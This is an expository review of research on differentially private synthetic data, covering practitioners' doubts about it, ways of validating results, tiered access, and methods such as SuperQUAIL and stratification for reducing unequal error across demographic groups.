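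Most of the 17 participants did not use private synthetic data and would consider it only as a last resort. Fourteen were sceptical of existing DP methods, 10 had concrete experience with synthetic data, and 14 wanted to check private results against real data. (The authors write that all the participants considered such checks necessary, but their figure counts 14.) Scepticism was about as common among people who knew the field well (nine out of 11) as among the rest (five out of six). The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that better explanations of DP would not be enough to win people over.

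One interviewee, a technical product manager, wanted to see that analyses had the same outcomes on real and synthetic data, which is roughly what epistemic parity means. Others wanted to look at cross-tabulations and scatterplots themselves. The economist who described how projects start also thought that nobody will publish with private synthetic data if others don't. Many interviewees did see uses for it, such as testing software or letting small labs share data that would otherwise be inaccessible.

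The sample of 17 people is small, and Rosenblatt and colleagues recruited some of them through their own professional network, so it cannot show how common these views are. They do cite a survey of more than 1,000 members of the American Economic Association, which found that economists were mostly unfamiliar with DP and divided on whether privacy justifies less useful data.

They make three recommendations. Researchers who build DP tools should test them on at least one real use case vetted by an outside partner, because cleaned-up public datasets leave out features such as missing values and rare groups. Organizations that use private data should publish the standards of evidence they expect, which may differ between, say, statisticians and social scientists. Data holders should offer tiered access, which the authors compare to a driver's license. A researcher would start with strongly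 protected, inaccurate synthetic data and, after showing promising results and safe handling, could apply for more accurate synthetic data or the original data.

Tiered access suits the way researchers explore data, but "promising results" is a risky criterion for granting more access. If noisy data produce many false positives, some applicants will have promising results only because of the noise, while others will miss real effects and never apply. Safe data handling and a sensible research plan would be better criteria.

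### Checking results without giving up privacy

The checks that interviewees asked for are hard to provide. A user needs access to the real records to compare them with the synthetic data, which were supposed to make that access unnecessary. If the data holder does the comparison instead, publishing the result reveals something about the records. Even confirming that a user's finding holds uses some of the privacy budget if the privacy guarantee is to cover the answer.

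A validation server is one compromise. *A Feasibility Study of Differentially Private Summary Statistics and Regression Analyses* (2021) describes it as a system that runs researchers' queries on confidential data after they have developed them elsewhere. One such server in the United States operated until September 2022. A validation server can add noise to its answers, but then all users share one privacy budget, and the answers become less accurate as the number of queries grows.

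For a few planned analyses this can still be the better option. In Montoya Perez and colleagues' experiments, a private test run directly on the original data always outperformed the same kind of test on synthetic data. The economist interviewed who raised the chicken-and-egg problem had run a validation server for ten years and doubted that servers were the answer. Another economist interviewed thought DP would not spread very far without some way of validating results.

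In *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025) try to choose and tune a method without using the real records. Data holders often test methods on a similar public dataset, because every trial run on the sensitive one uses some of the privacy budget. But similar public datasets are rare. When Hod helped to release Israel's registry of live births, he and his co-author found only one open dataset of births in the world, an American one.

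Their substitute is "surrogate public data", which a large language model generates from the dataset's schema, which lists the variables' names, types and possible values. The language model either writes artificial records directly or builds a causal model, which specifies how some variables depend on others. A program then samples records from the causal model. The language model never sees the sensitive records, so generating the surrogate data uses none of the privacy budget.

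Surrogate data worked best for pretraining classifiers. A classifier that had first learned from surrogate data was substantially more accurate after private training on the real data, particularly when the real dataset was small. Surrogate data also helped with tuning synthesizers, but less. The authors call the results for estimating the trade-off between privacy and usefulness "a complicated story", which is unfortunate for data users because this task is the closest of the three to what they want to know. Surrogate data cannot confirm a particular finding, because they contain the plausible relationships that a language model produces, and a researcher may be looking for one that nobody expects.

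The data may also not be public, because a language model may have been trained on sensitive records. Rosenblatt wrote on his website that treating such models as public data is "up for debate". A model may also have memorized the datasets that researchers use to evaluate it, which would make the results look too good. Hod and colleagues tested for such memorization.

### Usefulness first, privacy second

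DP guarantees privacy and then makes the data as useful as that guarantee allows. At the end of the 2023 paper, Rosenblatt and colleagues argue that many data holders would rather have a strong guarantee of usefulness and a measured privacy risk that they manage through policy and accountability. For example, an archive might require that the released data reproduce a set of important findings, estimate how easily a realistic attacker could identify someone in it, and bind users by contract.

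Others share the frustration with formal guarantees. *It does what it says on the tin* (2026) instead builds synthetic data from coarsened tables, and cites a review by Drechsler that raises many difficulties with requiring DP for data release.

The main argument for formal guarantees is that a risk assessment covers only the attacks its assessors have thought of, whereas DP limits what any attacker can learn from a person's inclusion, even with methods and outside data that do not exist yet. The Census Bureau relied on swapping for two decades before its own tests showed how much an attacker could recover. Dinur and Nissim also showed mathematically that promising accurate answers to too many questions gives up privacy, whatever the contract says, so a guarantee of usefulness has to be limited to a modest list of findings. Epistemic parity would then guarantee only those findings and would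 not protect against false discoveries.

Recent audits, which do not address the proposal directly, also suggest that formal guarantees make a practical difference. *Phantoms and Disclosures* (2026) detected significant leaks in synthetic data made without DP. With DP, apparent disclosures remained, but most were "phantoms" rather than true leaks. *Tight Auditing of Differential Privacy in MST and AIM* (2026) attacked two of the benchmark's synthesizers under worst-case conditions and produced the first audits at strict privacy budgets to come close to the theoretical limit on leakage. Outsiders can therefore test whether the software provides the privacy it guarantees. If an archive underestimates its attackers, the people in the data are harmed, and the archive cannot take back a published dataset. That risk remains even though, as a supporter of the 2023 proposal could argue, worst-case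 conditions may be rare and most archives may face weaker attackers.

Tiered access, which the authors recommended a year later, is easier to defend. The first tier can keep a strict formal guarantee, while contracts and supervision govern the few people given access beyond it.

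## Unequal error across demographic groups and two methods for reducing it

Synthetic data can represent a population accurately overall but misrepresent its smaller groups. Researchers call this the disparate impact of DP, after the term in American discrimination law for a rule that looks neutral but harms a protected group. Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich have proposed two methods for reducing it. One allocates more of the privacy budget to the variables that best predict an outcome in each group, and the other runs the synthesizer on each group separately.

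### Two sources of unequal error

One source of unequal error is the privacy noise, which is as large for small counts as for large ones and so distorts small groups most. Surveys are always less precise about small groups, but privacy noise widens the gap. The sampling error in a rate shrinks with the square root of the group's size, while the privacy error shrinks in proportion to the size. Suppose half of a group has jobs and ε = 0.1. With 10,000 people sampled from the group, the employment rate has a sampling error of about 0.5 percentage points and a privacy error of about 0.1. With 100 people, the errors are about 5 and 10 points. Larger samples therefore reduce the problem, as Watson also concludes.

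The other source of unequal error is the choice of marginals. A synthesizer usually picks those most informative about the data as a whole. If most people belong to one race, it may leave out the marginal linking race to income, and the model will then give minorities roughly the majority's incomes. Rosenblatt, Stoyanovich and Musco (2024), in *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact*, suspect that this explains much of the unequal error others have observed.

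A later experiment supports them. In *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) synthesized census survey records of Black and white people from the five most populous US states. They measured the share of records that would have to move to a different cell for the synthetic two-way tables to match the real ones. With MST at ε = 1, the average share was 7.9% for white men and 16.3% for Black men. Without privacy noise, the averages were 7.6% and 16.0%, so the noise caused almost none of the gap. A separate noiseless model for Black men cut their average to 6.9%, so their higher error came mostly from fitting a single simple model to everyone.

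Unequal error also appears outside synthetic data. Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, studied the standard method for training neural networks privately, which caps each record's influence and adds noise. The method reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned faces than for lighter-skinned ones, and more for tweets in African-American English than for other tweets. A theoretical analysis, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), traces such gaps partly to the cap, which removes more information from groups whose records would otherwise change the network most.

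The direction of the error is less predictable. *Robin Hood and Matthew Effects* (Ganev, Oprisanu and De Cristofaro, 2021) found that PrivBayes made minority groups too large relative to the majority, the "Robin Hood" effect, while a synthesizer based on neural networks made them too small. Either error gives a wrong answer to a researcher who wants to know how many people belong to a minority. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (Xu, Du and Wu, 2020) reports that the minority does not always lose more accuracy. In one comparison, men lost more, although the model had been less accurate for women before privacy was added.

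The harm an error does also depends on how people use the numbers. Fioretto, Tran and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *Decision Making with Differential Privacy under a Fairness Lens*, proved that unbiased noise causes no bias when an agency's formula is linear, but many formulas are not. Federal education grants, for example, depend on a district's share of all poor children, which is a ratio. In a simulation for New York, noisy counts tended to give small districts too much money and large ones too little, and some districts lost up to $42,000. Rules with a threshold, such as the one that entitles a language minority to translated ballots, give wrong results most often for places close to the threshold.

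### Spending the budget on useful variables

Rosenblatt, Allen and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Spending Privacy Budget Wisely and Fairly*, assume that the data holder knows what users want to predict, such as whether someone has a job. Their method, SuperQUAIL, adds a layer of private classifiers to an existing synthesizer. MST relies on tables of two or three variables, but employment may depend on age, schooling, disability and family situation together. A classifier can use all four at once.

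The method has four steps:

1. Spend part of the budget on fitting MST and part on training a private classifier that predicts the target.
2. Rank the other variables by their importance to that classifier, using artificial records from MST so that the ranking needs no further access to the real data.
3. Take the top few variables (between two and five in the experiments) and train a private classifier to predict each of them from all the others.
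4. Draw a record from MST, go through the chosen variables and the target in random order, and replace each value with the one its classifier predicts from the rest of the record. Repeat for as many records as needed.

The ranking uses SAGE, an existing measure of a variable's contribution to predictions. With d variables, the importance of variable X_i for a target Y is

(1/d) · Σ_S I(Y; X_i | X_S) / C(d−1, |S|)

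The sum runs over every set S of the other variables. I(Y; X_i | X_S) is how much X_i reveals about Y to someone who already knows the variables in S. Dividing by C(d−1, |S|), the number of sets of that size, makes each size count equally. The private version worked well on a large California dataset, where its top five variables at ε = 1 largely matched the true top five. It did much worse on a health insurance task with 7,693 records from New Mexico.

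The fair variants change three things. They rank the variables separately for each racial group, because different variables may matter in different groups. They pick from the group lists in turn and give the protected group preference in the last round. Finally, they adjust the confidence threshold above which the target classifier labels someone as employed. One variant, FSQ-Bal, adjusts this threshold to equalize false negatives (employed people labeled as not employed), and another minimizes false negatives for the protected group.

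(The fair variants divide the ranking budget among the group-specific classifiers. This seems unnecessarily cautious, since nobody is in two groups and parallel composition would allow each classifier the full amount.)

In the main experiment, Rosenblatt and colleagues predicted employment for 378,817 Californians, 61.4% of them white and 4.8% Black. They trained a classifier on real data, on MST's output and on FSQ-Bal's output, with ε = e^3 (about 20).

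| Group | Real data: accuracy / false negatives | MST | FSQ-Bal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 74.3% / 12% | 65.2% / 10% | 72.0% / 9% |
| White | 74.5% / 12% | 65.6% / 10% | 72.4% / 9% |
| Black | 71.8% / 16% | 58.6% / 21% | 66.8% / 9% |

FSQ-Bal is clearly better than MST for both groups, and it equalizes their false negative rates at 9%. But the accuracy gap between white and Black people is still 5.6 points, compared with 7.0 for MST and 2.7 on real data. Accuracy with FSQ-Bal is 2.1 points lower than on real data for white people and 5.0 points lower for Black people.

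The equal false negative rates also come with more false positives among Black people. Judging from the table, the classifier wrongly labels roughly 36% of Black people without jobs as employed on real data, and about 49% with FSQ-Bal. Whether that trade-off is good depends on how the predictions are used. If they are used to decide who gets help finding work, the people wrongly labeled as employed miss out.

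MST may not be a typical baseline. In *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, Bullwinkel, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) found that three of four synthesizers often made outcomes less fair, but that MST, the fourth, came close to non-private data in both fairness and accuracy. When Andrey and colleagues trained classifiers on MST's output to predict income, performance fell more for women than for men, but about equally for white and Black people of the same sex. The California table does show a racial gap, but that gap shouldn't be assumed to be a general property of MST.

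SuperQUAIL's larger weakness is the privacy budget it needs. At ε = 1 its advantage over MST was unreliable, and the New Mexico insurance task needed ε of 20 or more. At ε = 20, one person's record can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of almost 500 million, so the formal guarantee gives very little protection. Rosenblatt and colleagues also tried many settings to find the best way to divide the budget, and their privacy proof does not account for that search. A data holder who repeated the search on confidential records would have to count it toward the budget.

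MST also reproduced simple statistics such as averages and variances better than SuperQUAIL did. One likely reason is that a classifier fills in the most probable value. If 60% of people with a certain background have jobs, it may record all of them as employed, which helps prediction but distorts the employment rate. An agency that wants to publish data for general research would therefore be better off with a method other than SuperQUAIL.

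### Synthesizing each group separately

Stratification is simpler and needs no prediction task. The data holder divides people into groups, for example by race and sex, runs a private method on each group and combines the results in proportion to group size. Each person belongs to exactly one group, so by parallel composition the method can use the full ε on every group.

For an average, the combined estimate is

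p̂ = (1/n) · Σ |G_i| · p̂_i

where n is the total number of people, |G_i| is the size of group i and p̂_i is its private average. If a group of 9,000 people averages 14 years of schooling and a group of 1,000 averages 12, the overall figure is 13.8. The data holder could instead estimate the overall average afresh, but this would use more of the budget, and the answer might not match the group averages.

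The overall figure does become noisier. The noise in a group's average is inversely proportional to the group's size, |G_i|, so after multiplying by |G_i|, every group contributes about the same amount of noise to the total. The errors are independent and partly offset each other, so with k groups the total noise grows by a factor of at most √k, which is 3 for nine race categories.

The error is smaller when group sizes are uneven. The private average first trims extreme values, which limits how much one person can affect it. Large groups contain more extreme values and need a wider range, while small groups can use a narrower range and so need less noise. The worst case, in which all groups are the same size, is rare. In a New York census sample of 196,967 people, 70% belong to the largest of the nine race categories. Rosenblatt and colleagues model such sizes with a Dirichlet distribution,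 a standard description of random proportions, and estimate that the expected error lies about 80% of the way from the worst case to the best.

That estimate looks optimistic. If you put the actual New York group sizes into the same bound and ignore the minor terms, the factor falls only from about 2.7 to 2.3. The sample size probably better explains why stratification adds so little error in practice. On a schooling scale from 0 to 24, simple Laplace noise at ε = 1 shifts an average over 196,967 people by about 0.0001, and a shift three times as large would still be too small to notice.

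Stratification can also make the estimate of the overall average more accurate, because when groups differ a lot, knowing their exact shares removes part of the ordinary sampling error. Rosenblatt and colleagues saw this for schooling, working hours and commuting time using COINPRESS, a method that narrows the plausible range in steps. It worked less well for income, where a few very high values force a wide range in every group.

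### How well stratification works

To score their results, Rosenblatt and colleagues define parity error. (It is unrelated to epistemic parity, which counts surviving findings.) If f is the true statistic and M its private version, parity error is

ω · |(f(X) − M(X)) / f(X)| + Σ |(f(G_i) − M(G_i)) / f(G_i)|

The first term is the relative error for the whole population, with a weight ω, and the sum adds the relative error for each group. (The accompanying text describes an average over groups, but the formula is a sum, so the score tends to rise with the number of groups.)

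Parity error is the sum of the groups' errors, so it does not measure inequality between them. Errors of 5% and 5% in two groups give the same sum as errors of 1% and 9%. A method that improves every group will lower parity error even if it widens the gap between the minority and the majority. A low score still means that total error is low, but a report also has to give the error for each group.

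The researchers tested stratified versions of MST, GEM and AIM on the New York sample, with budgets from ε = 0.01 to ε = 5. They trained classifiers on the output to predict employment. For ε of 1 or more, stratification reduced accuracy by at most 2%, and it seemed to harm overall usefulness only when ε was below 0.1.

Parity error fell most clearly for GEM. The caption of a chart comparing GEM and AIM on the averages of all the variables gives the reduction as at least 200%, but an error cannot fall by more than 100%. GEM has trouble with the groups when it models everyone together and does much better with a separate model for each, so the caption probably means that the error is several times larger with a single model than with separate ones.

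Stratification had mixed results for AIM, which adapts its measurements to the budget and may already capture small groups without it. On the averages, ordinary AIM did better at small budgets and stratified AIM did better at larger ones. On three-way marginals, by contrast, stratification helped when ε was below 1 and could hurt when the budget was large. Rosenblatt and colleagues recommend stratified AIM as the safer choice when the budget is small, but only the results on three-way marginals support this.

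Andrey and colleagues tested the same idea two years later. They do not cite the earlier paper and apparently did not know of it. The table shows their results for Black men at ε = 10. The first two columns show the error in two-way tables, as above. The last two show how much worse a classifier becomes at ranking people by income, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100.

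| Synthesizer | Table error, one model | Table error, separate models | Ranking loss, one model | Ranking loss, separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MST | 16.1 | 7.8 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| PrivBayes | 14.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| AIM | 8.2 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

Separate models roughly halved the table error for all three synthesizers. With MST, however, the classifier's loss almost doubled, so the synthetic records matched the data on Black men more closely in simple tables but were less useful for predictions about them. A model of one group is trained on fewer people and can miss a relationship that a model of everyone would capture.

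At ε = 1 most of AIM's gain disappeared, and its three-way and four-way tables for Black people became slightly worse. This contradicts the 2024 advice to stratify AIM when the budget is tight. The two papers' results also differ at large budgets, where Andrey and colleagues found that stratifying AIM helped a great deal. They limited how many marginals AIM could measure, which may explain the difference at large budgets. Ordinary AIM therefore could not use a large budget to reach the smaller groups, which it apparently did in New York.

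### Group sizes and very small groups

Rosenblatt and colleagues assume that the group sizes are public, which is reasonable for a state but often not for a single hospital. Andrey and colleagues avoid this assumption by using 1% of the privacy budget to count the groups. At ε = 1, the typical error in each count is 100 people, which hardly matters for groups of several thousand.

When the New York researchers divided their sample by race and sex, the groups ranged from 70,881 white women to two Alaska Native men. Stratification represents each group as well as if it were the only one in the data, but a private model of two people consists almost entirely of noise. Someone has to either merge such small groups, which affects whose differences the data will show, or accept that the data cannot describe them.

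### Changing the data instead

Other researchers use "fair" to mean something different. They assume that the real data reflect discrimination and try to remove it from the synthetic version.

*SAFES* (Giddens, Lang and Liu, 2024) first generates private synthetic records with an ordinary synthesizer, then edits them so that good outcomes are about equally common across groups. The editing uses only synthetic records, so it causes no further privacy loss. It changes the overall distribution as little as possible and limits how much any one record can change. In a test on the Adult dataset, it could lower a record's income category with a probability of at most 10% and could not change education by more than one stage.

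On Adult, the edited data gave fairer predictions, and accuracy stayed around 80%. But the most thorough version of the editing is slow with many variables, and this test used only five. On a German credit dataset, a faster combination almost eliminated the gap between men and women in predicted creditworthiness, but accuracy fell from 76% to 57%. Most of that drop came from the synthesizer, not the privacy noise or the editing.

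An earlier method, PreFair, builds fairness into MST. As Giddens and colleagues describe it, the model may connect a protected attribute to the outcome only through permitted variables. For instance, sex could affect predicted income through occupation but not directly. The model either meets this condition or doesn't, so the data holder cannot trade some fairness for accuracy. PreFair also cannot repair synthetic data already released.

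Both methods suit a company that wants to train a less biased hiring or lending model, but they are a poor fit for social science. A sociologist who studies the pay gap between men and women needs the data to show its true size, and can't measure it if the method has removed it. Stratification and SuperQUAIL are at least meant to describe each group as it is, although SuperQUAIL's threshold adjustment already goes some way toward editing the data.

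### Whether privacy and fairness conflict in principle

Giddens and colleagues cite two proofs, by Cummings and co-authors in 2019 and by Agarwal in 2021, that no algorithm can be private, fair and usefully accurate at once. The core of the argument is that under DP with δ = 0, changing one record never reduces a possible output's probability to zero. Changing records one at a time can turn any dataset into any other, so an output that is possible for one dataset is possible for every dataset. A private algorithm that must always produce a perfectly fair classifier can therefore produce only classifiers that are fair for every conceivable population, and such a classifier must give everyone the same answer.

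This result is narrow. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *FFPDG*, point out that the proof relies on test data that can differ greatly from the data at hand. The result also concerns perfect fairness with certainty, so it does not rule out error rates that are almost always nearly equal.

In some settings, noise makes predictions fairer. Under local DP, people randomize their own answers before sharing them. *Optimal Fairness under Local Differential Privacy* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2025) presents a way to add noise to the sensitive attribute that made classifiers treat groups more equally while keeping accuracy close to that of non-private models. Ghoukasian and Asoodeh know of no impossibility result for this setting. The noise helps because it hides who belongs to which group, but a researcher comparing the groups needs that information.

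Most of the conflict between privacy and equal accuracy in published data comes from design. Using separate models halved the table error for Black men at the same ε, so privacy had not made the larger error unavoidable. A suitable synthesizer can describe a group of thousands fairly well under a moderate privacy budget.

Accuracy and privacy do conflict for groups of a few people, because an accurate table about two men describes each of them. A data holder could reduce the error by giving small groups a larger ε. But a group 100 times smaller would need 100 times the ε to get the same relative error in a count, and minorities would then have the weakest privacy protection in the data.
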